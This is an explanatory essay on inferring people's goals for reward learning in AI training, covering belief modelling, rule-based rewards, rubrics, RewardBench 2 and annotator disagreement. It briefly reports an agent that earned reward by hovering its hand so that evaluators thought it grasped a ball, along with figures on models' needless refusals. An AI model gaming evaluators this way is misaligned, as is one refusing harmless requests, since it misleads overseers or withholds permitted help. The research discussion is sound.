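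Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that a realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is and when it operates. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd explanations. Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity still couldn't distinguish Alice's goals from their exact opposites.

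They describe the result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", and conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make such assumptions all the time. When a chess player leaves her queen undefended, spectators generally agree that she has made a mistake and still wants to win.

Behaviour isn't the only evidence of what people want. De Font-Reaulx points to studies in neuroscience suggesting that the brain computes expected values, which could count against a planner that reverses every goal. This narrows the problem, but a researcher who finds a brain signal that predicts Alice's choices still has to decide whether it represents what she wants, what she expects or merely what she is used to. Anyone who infers goals from choices should therefore state her assumptions about how people choose and test as many as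 she can.

### Learning goals and beliefs together

Marklund and Van Roy make one such assumption, with a surprisingly good result. Their program fits two functions to the choices, one for the reward from what happens in a clip and one for the value of the state in which it ends. A false belief about what happens later should then affect the value function but not the reward function.

Their theorem has two premises. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures. The second is that she has a belief, possibly wrong, about how the world will continue after a clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she expects to follow it. If both premises hold, any pair of functions that fits her preferences over clips includes a reward that correctly represents what she wants. The second premise rules out the perverse Alice,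 so the theorem doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's.

To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side of the grid, so she put a high value on the other corners. The program recovered nearly the same reward from both people's choices, though it needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that assumed the second person's beliefs were correct could have concluded that she wanted the robot at the edges. The simulated people chose by exactly the formula the program was fitting, so the experiment shows that the method works if the formula is right but doesn't test whether real people follow it.

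Part of the formula is easy to test. When two clips end in the same state, the expected future is the same for both and should cancel out. A researcher could tell half of her annotators that the robot can pass through walls and the other half that it can't. If the two groups made different choices between clips with the same ending, their beliefs would be affecting their choices in some way the formula leaves out. Marklund and Van Roy found that comparing clips with the same ending made learning faster.

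The second premise also requires the person to believe that nothing in a clip changes how often each state occurs in the long run. This part is harder to accept, because a clip might show a robot breaking an irreplaceable vase. The method also assumes a single set of goals, so it can't be applied directly to annotators who want different things.

Even a perfect separation of means from ends leaves the developer with a decision. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help a person to smoke if he smokes only because he thinks it is harmless. The developer could find out what the person believes and what he would want if he knew better, and still have to decide whether the system should serve that informed preference or his current one.

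### What annotators think they saw

An annotator can also be wrong about what happened in the clip, like Ben with his can. In an early experiment at OpenAI, an agent was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only hovering in front of the ball, and they rewarded the agent for it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such feedback according to what the evaluator believed she saw. If she approved because she thought the hand had grasped the ball, the developer should reward grasping.

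They represent each clip by a list of features, such as how near the hand is to the ball and whether it is holding it. The evaluator's rating is the sum of the features she believes are present, each multiplied by how much she likes it. The clip's true worth is the same sum, but with the features that are actually present. To solve for how much the evaluator likes each feature, the developer has to know the features, how they depend on what happened, and what the evaluator believes after seeing each video.

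Suppose the only features are "near the ball" and "holding the ball", and the evaluator always thinks a nearby hand is holding the ball. She gives 5 points when the hand is near and 0 when it is far. These ratings show that the two features are worth 5 points together, but not how to divide the points between them, so hovering without grasping could be worth anything. If a side camera then lets her see clearly that a nearby hand is empty, and she gives it 0, all 5 points must come from holding the ball.

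Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the true worth of every clip if each clip's real list of features can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the lists that evaluators believed they saw. In the example, "near but not holding" can't be built from "near and holding" alone, and the side camera supplies what is missing. The developer should therefore look for videos that lead evaluators to form new combinations of beliefs.

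Some of these assumptions are easy to check. After each clip, the developer can ask evaluators whether the hand was holding the ball and compare their answers with the simulator's records. Choosing the features is harder. Lang and Forré point out that a model with a single feature called "goodness" will fit any feedback, but to use it the developer would already need to know how good each clip was. A good fit therefore doesn't show that she has the right features. Lang and Forré concede that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use, and prove that a different list will work if it can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical, and it is not yet known whether such a list would match what evaluators have in mind.

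### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Annotators may also be wrong about how skilful the agent is. Suppose one clip shows a car taking a short road along a cliff edge, and another shows it taking a longer road inland. An annotator who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road. If the car learns from her choice but sometimes swerves, it will eventually go over the edge. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators should judge each action by how well the trained agent will be able to follow it up.

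The damage from a mistaken belief has a provable limit. If the annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ) in expected return. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 2 points reduces expected return by at most 20. The proof assumes that preferences contain no noise, that each clip lasts one step, and that the agent learns a separate rule for each state. A neural network violates the last assumption, because what it learns in one state affects what it does in others.

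Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations in a small grid with two cliff squares, where the agent slipped, or took a random action, with a fixed probability. When the agent never slipped, training on labels from an annotator who knew this gave an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for labels from one who thought it slipped half the time. When the agent did slip half the time, labels based on the true rate gave −7.36, and labels that assumed it never slipped gave −8.45. Correct beliefs did not always give the higher return. When the agent slipped 10% of the time, labels that assumed it never slipped gave 3.11, compared with 1.47 for labels based on the true rate.

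An experiment tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices. It started with 259 participants and kept 46 in each of three groups after checks on attention and quality. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, one watched a video of it drifting between lanes and crashing, and the third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and left less room for error. People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence.

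The crash video might have made people more nervous about driving in general instead of changing what they believed about this car. To check this, the researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed, and GPT-4 rated the crash group's answers as expressing more concern about safety. A stronger test would show some participants a crash by a different car. If they became just as cautious, beliefs about the original car's ability would be a poor explanation for the caution.

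The proposed remedy is to show annotators unselected recordings of the agent's current behaviour before they judge, and to update the recordings during training. This assumes that current behaviour is a good guide to what the agent will do afterwards. Developers can test this assumption by comparing the number of mistakes the trained car makes with the number annotators expected. They could also misuse the method by showing only successful drives, which would lead annotators to prefer bolder driving.

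### Choices in varied environments

A researcher can change an annotator's situation and see whether her choice changes, instead of modelling her beliefs. If Alice switches to ice cream when offered a version as healthy as vegetables, she was probably eating vegetables for her health. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) showed that this method can recover a person's reward function, apart from its scale and a constant, if the observer sees her best choices in environments that cover every possible way for actions to have effects.

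The same method applies to the resident who carries her plates one at a time. At a drop rate of 5%, her behaviour showed only that her penalty for a broken plate was above 6.5. Suppose a researcher gives her robots with different drop rates, and she allows stacking at 3% but not at 4%. Her penalty must then lie between about 8.4 and 11.5. Testing more rates between 3% and 4% would narrow the range.

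The result assumes that she knows the drop rate each time and makes the best choice given her goals. Suppose she always thinks the rate is twice the true rate. She would stop allowing stacks at a true rate of about 3.4%, as someone with a penalty of 10 would, although hers is 4.5. Asking her to estimate the rates would reveal the mistake, but adding more robots wouldn't.

The right response is less clear if the resident estimates the rates correctly and still reacts more strongly to small risks than the formula allows. A researcher could correct for this as a bias or take it as a sign that she minds the gamble itself. Both accounts may fit her choices in every environment, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The researcher might tell her what her choices imply and ask whether she wants to change them, but would then be assuming that her considered answer is a better guide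 than her first one.

### Feedback after the outcome

A developer can avoid relying on annotators' forecasts by asking for their judgement once the results are known. Waiting for real results is often slow, so *RLHS* (2025) simulates them. Evaluators see what would probably happen after a person followed an AI's advice, and only then rate it. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, models trained this way gave advice that served users significantly better than advice from models trained on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. This suggests that forecasts were part of the problem, since the evaluators' goals presumably stayed the same.

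The method replaces the annotator's prediction with the simulator's, so it helps only if the simulator is more accurate. Developers can test that by following some real cases and comparing the outcomes with the simulator's predictions. They also have to decide how far ahead to simulate. If the simulation shows Alice how she feels an hour after dinner, she still has to guess what vegetables will do for her over twenty years. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages, and suggests simulations that adapt to the situation.

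Judging by results can also make a bad gamble look good. Suppose an evaluator with the original plate weights sees one simulated outcome for each method of carrying plates. Single plates score 2.0, while a stack scores 3.5 if it arrives and −40.5 in the 5% of cases where it falls. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she prefers the stack 82% of the time when it arrives and almost never when it falls, so the stack wins about 78% of all comparisons. A reward model trained to score the methods from these comparisons would favour stacking, even though its expected score is only 1.3. If she had known the drop rate and judged the methods in advance, she would have chosen single plates 67% of the time.

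The mistake arises because a set of comparisons gives one disaster no more weight than one slightly slower trip. The developer could ask for numerical ratings instead, which would average 1.3 for the stack if the evaluator used the scale consistently. She could also show the evaluator a hundred simulated trips at once, with about five ending in broken plates, and ask which method the evaluator would choose for the next hundred.

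## Dividing a language model's reward into criteria that can be checked

An annotator who prefers one chatbot response to another may be reacting to its accuracy, its length, its tone or its refusal to help. A single score can't show which of these mattered. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some annotators who ranked responses about self-harm for OpenAI favoured the ones with an American suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help someone in another country. If the developer had asked annotators separately whether the number would work for the user, their answers could have been checked.

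Developers therefore often split the judgement into smaller questions, answer each one, and combine the answers with weights. The result is much like the sum for the plates. There is a right answer, or nearly one, to whether a response contains an apology, but not to how much the apology should count.

### Tests and proofs

The simplest design uses a program to assign the reward. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code it runs a set of tests, and for a formal proof it checks every step. Researchers call these verifiable rewards.

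The program can still make mistakes. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wanted to grade answers to real users' mathematics questions. Exact matching was unreliable because correct answers differed in rounding and units. They then used a language model to compare the answers, but it also made errors, so they checked every mathematics example by hand.

A right answer may also leave out something the developer wants. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, points out that a reward for the final answer does not depend on the reasoning behind it. A model whose two errors cancel out gets the full reward. Whether code passes its tests is a fact, but somebody chose what to test and may have left out whether another programmer could read the code.

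### Attribute scores

For HelpSteer2, a dataset that Nvidia released in 2024, people rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on these ratings predicts all five scores, and the developer combines them using weights. ArmoRM, a reward model from the same year, has a small extra network that sets the weights based on the prompt, so the weights for a mathematics question can differ from those for a poem request.

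Whether a response is correct is mostly a factual question that a rater can check. Raters might also agree about how wordy a response is, but a developer who gives verbosity a negative weight has decided that wordiness is bad. In ArmoRM, an extra network learns the weights from people's comparisons of responses, so the weights reflect how much annotators care about length, which doesn't settle how much they should care.

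### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues developed a method for teaching a model when and how to refuse requests. It starts from two written policies, which contain most of the value choices. One defines unsafe requests in four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The other states whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or decline with sympathy. Mu and colleagues assume that the people responsible have already agreed on both policies, and leave open how they should reach agreement.

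The researchers then wrote 21 propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology" and one about whether the response criticises the user's request. A grader language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a response. Rules based on the policies rank combinations of these propositions. When the model should refuse, a short apology with a clear refusal ranks highest, a refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and a response with forbidden content ranks last.

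The reward adds these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model, which the researchers had trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = ordinary score + sum of (weight × probability that the proposition is true).

(The sum also includes a few terms for combinations of propositions.) A training program fits the weights so that the better of two responses beats the worse one by at least 1 point. For each pair it computes a penalty of

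max(0, 1 + reward of the worse response − reward of the better response)

and adjusts the weights to make the average penalty small.

Suppose the ordinary reward model gives 0.2 to a polite refusal and 0.5 to a refusal that lectures the user, and the two are otherwise alike. The weight on lecturing then has to be −1.3 or lower to put the polite refusal a full point ahead. If the ordinary model had scored them equally, −1 would be enough. The extra 0.3 corrects the ordinary model's error, much as X's weights partly correct for how rare an action is. The fitted weight therefore doesn't measure how strongly anyone at OpenAI objects to lecturing. Once the ranking is fixed, finding weights that reproduce it is an empirical problem.

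To test the graders, the researchers labelled 518 responses by hand. The largest grader was right about 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%. The largest grader's accuracy ranged from 99.6% for threatening language, through 90.9% for apologies, to 82.9% for whether the response was complete and accurate, the proposition that depends most on knowing the subject. These figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers also used the same responses to improve the grader's instructions.

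Small errors in grading individual propositions add up. The reward for a brief refusal uses 15 propositions, and if the grader got each one right 93.6% of the time independently, it would get all 15 right for only 37% of responses. The rankings were much more accurate than this suggests, with a worse response ranked above the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for brief refusals and 1.5% for requests the model should answer. But the test responses were synthetic, and the researchers had used the propositions to confirm that each response had the intended traits, so these responses were easier to grade than real ones would be.

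In a human evaluation, the model trained this way avoided forbidden content in 97.3% of its responses and answered 97.0% of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. Mu and colleagues combine the two rates into an F1 score, an average that treats them symmetrically, and their method scores 97.1 to the other model's 91.7. Someone who thinks one percentage point of unsafe responses is worse than about 4.5 points of needless refusals should prefer the model trained on human labels.

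They also tried setting the weights by hand on a smaller model. When they multiplied the hand-set weights by ten, the share of safe responses rose from 96.2% to 98.6%, and the share of harmless requests answered fell from 90.3% to 87.7%. (The table with these figures has two column headings swapped, as a comparison with the paper's other results shows.)

### Weighted rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging the response to one particular prompt. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, scores responses with rubrics that doctors wrote. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use rubrics for training as well. Their reward is

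reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

A verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion, "the answer is correct".

For about 20,000 medical prompts, GPT-4o wrote rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria from reference answers and labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers chose weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for these labels. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each response met each criterion. In another version, it read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. This version worked best overall, but the developer can't see how the judge weights the criteria.

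Gunjal and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations. A model trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric scored 23.9%. Training with rubrics raised the score to 34.8% when doctors wrote them and 35.9% when a language model wrote them from reference answers. Without reference answers, the language model's rubrics gave 32.0%, so expert knowledge seems to matter more than who writes the rubrics. GPT-4o mini also did the final scoring, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. Rubric training on science prompts also improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, by up to 7% in relative terms. That gain is harder to explain that way, because the questions have fixed answers.

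The four designs differ in who judges the criteria and who sets the weights.

| Design | Judge of each criterion | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and proofs | A program | Usually a single criterion, so none needed |
| Attribute scores | A model trained on people's ratings | The developer, or a network fitted to people's comparisons |
| Rule-based rewards | A language model | Fitted to a ranking that follows from written policies |
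| Rubrics | A language model | Numbers the researchers choose, or the judge's own impression |

In 2026 developers often combine verifiable rewards with rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work that used verifiable rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone. Other researchers add rubrics to mathematics problems to penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Graders' instructions have also become more detailed. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the grader scores one item at a time on a scale that describes each level, is given worked examples, and must cite evidence from the response. This makes it easier for a person to check a grade and, if it is wrong, find out why.

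### Two responses and three criteria

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to take for a headache that has lasted three days. A rubric for grading the responses has three criteria, and two graders agree on which responses meet each criterion.

| Criterion | Response A | Response B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct maximum daily dose | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
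| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | Yes | No | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Is under 100 words long | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With the first weights, A scores 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 and B scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. The second set only swaps the weights for "Important" and "Optional", but A now scores 0.65 and B scores 0.85. A more accurate grader would make no difference. A public health service might choose the first set, while a hospital whose nurses use the chatbot for quick reminders and already know the warning signs might choose the second.

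Brevity may also be an instrumental goal, as eating vegetables would be for Alice if she ate them for her health. A developer who rewards brevity only because she thinks people stop reading after 100 words can test whether they do.

### How to read RewardBench 2

Benchmarks for reward models also mix the two kinds of question. In most of RewardBench 2, a reward model scores four responses to a prompt and gets a point if it ranks the correct one first, so guessing would give 25%. The overall score averages six categories, and "correct" means something different in each. The table gives scores for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best average in the RewardBench 2 paper (Malik et al., 2025), and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a judge. Newer models may do better.

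| Category (examples) | What makes a response correct | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (475) | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both judge it the accurate one | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics (183) | It matches the majority answer of several models, and a person has checked it | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Precise instructions (160) | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 |
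| Safety (450) | It complies or refuses as a written policy requires | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus (495) | It answers the original prompt, and the others answer an altered one | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties (102) | It is any of several right answers, such as a colour of the rainbow | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The factuality and mathematics questions have right answers, but their answer keys aren't equally reliable. For factuality, the researchers threw out about 30% of the examples because the two language models disagreed, and checked only some of the rest. If both models make the same factual error, a reward model that scores the correct answer higher will lose a point. More research could correct such errors.

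A safety score measures how closely a reward model follows one policy on refusals. Malik and colleagues left out several kinds of request, including subjective questions and questions that treat the model as a person, because people disagree about how a model should respond to them. This makes the benchmark's correct answers less contentious, but the 96.7% score doesn't cover the disputed cases. A company with a stricter policy might reasonably want a reward model that scores lower.

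The benchmark has no category for style alone. The closest is Focus, which covers the general quality of responses, but its wrong answers are off topic, so a reward model can reject them even if it can't distinguish good prose from bad.

For precise instructions, the researchers weren't sure whether a poor response that obeys the rule is better than a good response that breaks it. They avoided this value choice by taking all four responses to a prompt from the same model, so that their quality would be about equal.

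Giving the six categories equal weight is also a choice. On factuality and mathematics alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 82.7 and Skywork 81.1, which reverses their overall order. This 1.6-point gap is weak evidence, because a score of 80% on 183 examples has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Gemini's 12-point lead in mathematics is more convincing.

Averages from different papers may also cover different examples. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests judges that use rubrics, leaves out the Ties category and sets aside 100 examples from each of the other categories to develop its method. This leaves 60 examples for precise instructions. Its average therefore can't be compared with those in the table.

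A reward model with a high benchmark score does not always train a language model well. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the score on RewardBench 2 and how well a reward model picked the best of 16 responses. But when they used each of 17 reward models to train a language model, those with scores from about 50 to 68 gave similar results, and some high scorers did badly because they came from a different model family than the model being trained. For the original RewardBench, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher scores were associated with worse results after training.

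### Values inherited from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then used word lists from psychology to compare agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual achievement, with communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

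Across 54 versions of the question, half of which asked about the worst thing instead of the greatest, Llama-based models favoured agency more and Gemma-based models favoured communion more. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random rank from the family that favours a kind of word would beat one from the other family about 61% of the time. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words, while those for the Llama models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

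The two groups of developers might have used different preference data, so the researchers also trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed but then persisted, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000. A reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000. Before any reward training, the Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in how likely they were to produce the words.

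These tests use one-word answers, and a reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" may not score a long response about divorce or careers any differently from a model that doesn't. Still, two reward models trained on the same annotators' choices can differ on matters those choices didn't settle. A developer can measure the difference with the same method before picking a base model.

### Truthfulness data and political lean

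Training a reward model only on facts may not avoid this problem. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then had them score pairs of political statements, one from the left and one from the right. The models tended to score the left-leaning statements higher, and the lean was stronger in larger models. Existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences leaned the same way.

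Christian and colleagues note that the study did not establish what caused the lean. The truthfulness data may contain political claims, which a researcher could remove before training again. The true statements may also share a style with the left-leaning ones, which she could test by rewriting both sides in the same style. Or the lean may come from the base model. The experiments with Llama and Gemma make this more plausible, but they measured agency and communion, not politics. She could test it directly by training reward models from several base models on the same truthfulness data and measuring the lean before and after.

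Another possibility is that the left-leaning statements in the test were more often true. The question of whether human activity is warming the climate has a right answer, and a reward model trained on truth should score that answer higher whichever party agrees with it, but whether the state should tax the rich more to help the poor is at least partly a question of values. A researcher could have fact-checkers identify the pairs in which neither statement is better supported, then repeat the test on those pairs. If the lean disappeared, it would mostly have reflected differences in factual accuracy. If it remained, training on truth would have left or created a preference that the true statements in the data don't justify.

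### How annotators rank conflicting principles

Even when principles are written down, someone still has to choose between them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, in which people had compared pairs of responses for safety. For each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", they had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair followed the principle better, or whether neither did.

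In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. The researchers counted how often the annotators sided with each principle in these conflicts, and found that no principle won every time. They gave each principle a priority score using the same logistic formula that connects scores to choices in the Bradley–Terry model. In the Anthropic data, annotators gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and low priority to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. This part of the dataset was about avoiding harm, so another task might have produced a different order.

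In other pairs, at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it. Annotators still chose the other response 28.9% of the time in the Anthropic data and 14.4% of the time in the PKU data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh. A single principle is enough to count as a consensus, so an annotator might have had a good reason that wasn't among the 21, such as one response being badly written. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. It went against the consensus in under 1% of cases when it acted as an annotator, but the consensus was its own. People could check a sample of its judgements to see how much of the 28.9% comes from its errors. (Separating annotators' mistakes from real differences in values takes more than one label per pair.)

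The researchers also compared how people and models rank the 21 principles, measuring the share of pairs that two annotators put in opposite orders. Random rankings would differ on about half the pairs. Reward models trained on the Anthropic data differed from the human ranking on 14% and 21% of pairs. The language models then trained with them differed on 71% and 44%, slightly more than before the training. GPT-4o differed on 35%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 37% and DeepSeek-V3 on 53%.

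So a reward model can learn its annotators' priorities fairly well without passing them on. But the 71% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which went against the consensus in about two-thirds of cases, worse than chance. The researchers had asked the model which of two responses it preferred, and it may have been bad at that kind of question. They could instead have it write its own responses to prompts where principles conflict, and count how often the responses follow each principle.

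## Telling annotators' mistakes from differences in values

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two answers about paracetamol. Seventy choose A, which lists the warning signs, and 30 choose B, which is shorter. Some of the 30 may have slipped, for instance by clicking the wrong button. Some may hold a false belief that makes A's warnings seem pointless, such as that a headache is never a sign of anything serious. Others may prefer a short answer. A developer can correct a slip by asking again and a false belief by supplying evidence. The people who prefer a short answer haven't made a mistake, so evidence about headaches won't change their minds. The developer has to decide how much their preference should count.

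A reward model trained on these votes would score A about 0.85 points higher whether the annotators split because some made mistakes or because their values differ.

### Asking the same person twice

Suppose all 100 annotators prefer A, but each has a 30% chance of choosing B by mistake on any comparison. If the developer shows one of them the same pair twice, and the mistakes are independent, she chooses A both times with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and B both times with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so her two answers match 58% of the time. If instead 70 people always want A and 30 always want B, each person's answers match 100% of the time. With one answer per person, both cases give the same 70–30 split however many annotators the developer hires, but a second answer from the same people distinguishes them.

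Real data will usually contain both slips and stable differences, and repeated answers can help to separate them. If annotators give the same answer twice 82% of the time, each slips about 10% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With that many slips, a 70–30 split in favor of A means that 75 of 100 annotators really prefer A, because those 75 give A 67.5 votes on average and the other 25 add 2.5 by mistake. This calculation assumes that everyone slips equally often and that nobody remembers their first answer.

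*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Ten people returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. If every change was a switch to the other answer, that would fit a slip rate of 20%, but some people may only have moved to "about the same". They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". These groups contained only 46 and 29 comparisons, respectively, so the gap could be due to chance.

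People may be more consistent when they describe texts than when they say which one they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and later rated the same pairs in reverse order. They gave the same rating for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24 cases.

A developer who doesn't want to repeat questions can look for circular choices instead, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) suggests. If someone prefers A to B to C but slips 30% of the time, her answers to the three possible comparisons will form a circle 21% of the time. If she never slips, they won't form one. But her preferences might really be circular, which repeating the questions would reveal.

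Developers often can't run these checks on old data, because preference datasets don't reliably record which annotator gave which answer, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). In new data, reading behaviour may provide a clue. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found more disagreement among annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice. Rereading like this could be a sign of indecision, but it doesn't show what the annotators were undecided about.

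### Supplying the missing fact

An annotator who wrongly believes that headaches are never serious will choose B every time, and so will one who wants a short answer, so asking twice can't distinguish them. The developer could instead show both of them a page from a medical guideline on when a headache needs urgent care and see who changes their answer.

The developer needs a comparison group, because annotators who made a mistake also change their answers when asked again. If all 100 annotators prefer A but choose B by mistake 30% of the time, about 21 of the 30 who chose B will choose A on the second try, whatever they read in between. The developer should therefore give the guideline to a random half of the annotators and an irrelevant text to the rest. Any difference in how often the two halves switch is an effect of the guideline.

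| Why 30 people chose B | How often all 100 repeat their answer | What the guideline does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 58% | Nothing beyond the usual switching |
| A stable false belief | 100% | The 30 switch to A |
| A stable wish for a short answer | 100% | The 30 stay with B |

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) ran a related experiment on a different task. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason for every label. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and reasons, without names, and judged whether each one made sense. In one pair, the first sentence said that a price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that it could be as much as $5. One annotator had labeled this a contradiction but rejected that label in the second round, when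 the reasons shown included a colleague's remark that the text gives only the lowest price.

After seeing their colleagues' reasons, the annotators stood by 88.6% of their 1,933 labels and reasons. Removing the rest raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the annotators would admit to some of their mistakes, but much of the disagreement remained. The experiment had no group that reviewed its labels without seeing colleagues' reasons, so it can't show how many annotators learned something and how many just noticed a slip or gave in to their colleagues.

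Finding the right fact to supply is harder than running the test. If an annotator chose B because she thinks one of A's warnings is wrong, a page about headaches in general may leave her answer unchanged, and the developer would then mistake her belief for a preference. Asking annotators for their reasons first would make that mistake less likely.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, manually sorted disagreements from two datasets by cause. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 disputed pairs in each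 dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to see how well they agreed on the causes. A disagreement can have several causes, so the causes' shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
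| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors. The table only partly supports this. Its last row covers errors in the responses, such as invented facts, which some annotators may miss and others may notice but not mind. No row covers annotators' own mistakes. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses. If one response was much longer than the other, they might have attributed the disagreement to length when one annotator had been careless. Repeated labels would help to check for such carelessness.

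Some disagreements about style may also come from missing facts. Annotators often judge answers to questions that other people asked. Two annotators might disagree about a technical explanation of Schrödinger's cat because one imagines that a physics student asked and the other imagines a child. Telling them who asked could end the disagreement. Annotators may also not know what an unclear request meant, which the user could tell them. For example, when a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described the virtues of such a server and the other began to act as one.

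The causes of disagreement between annotators can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes ambiguous wording that people from different groups read in systematically different ways, so clearer wording might remove a disagreement that looks like a difference in values.

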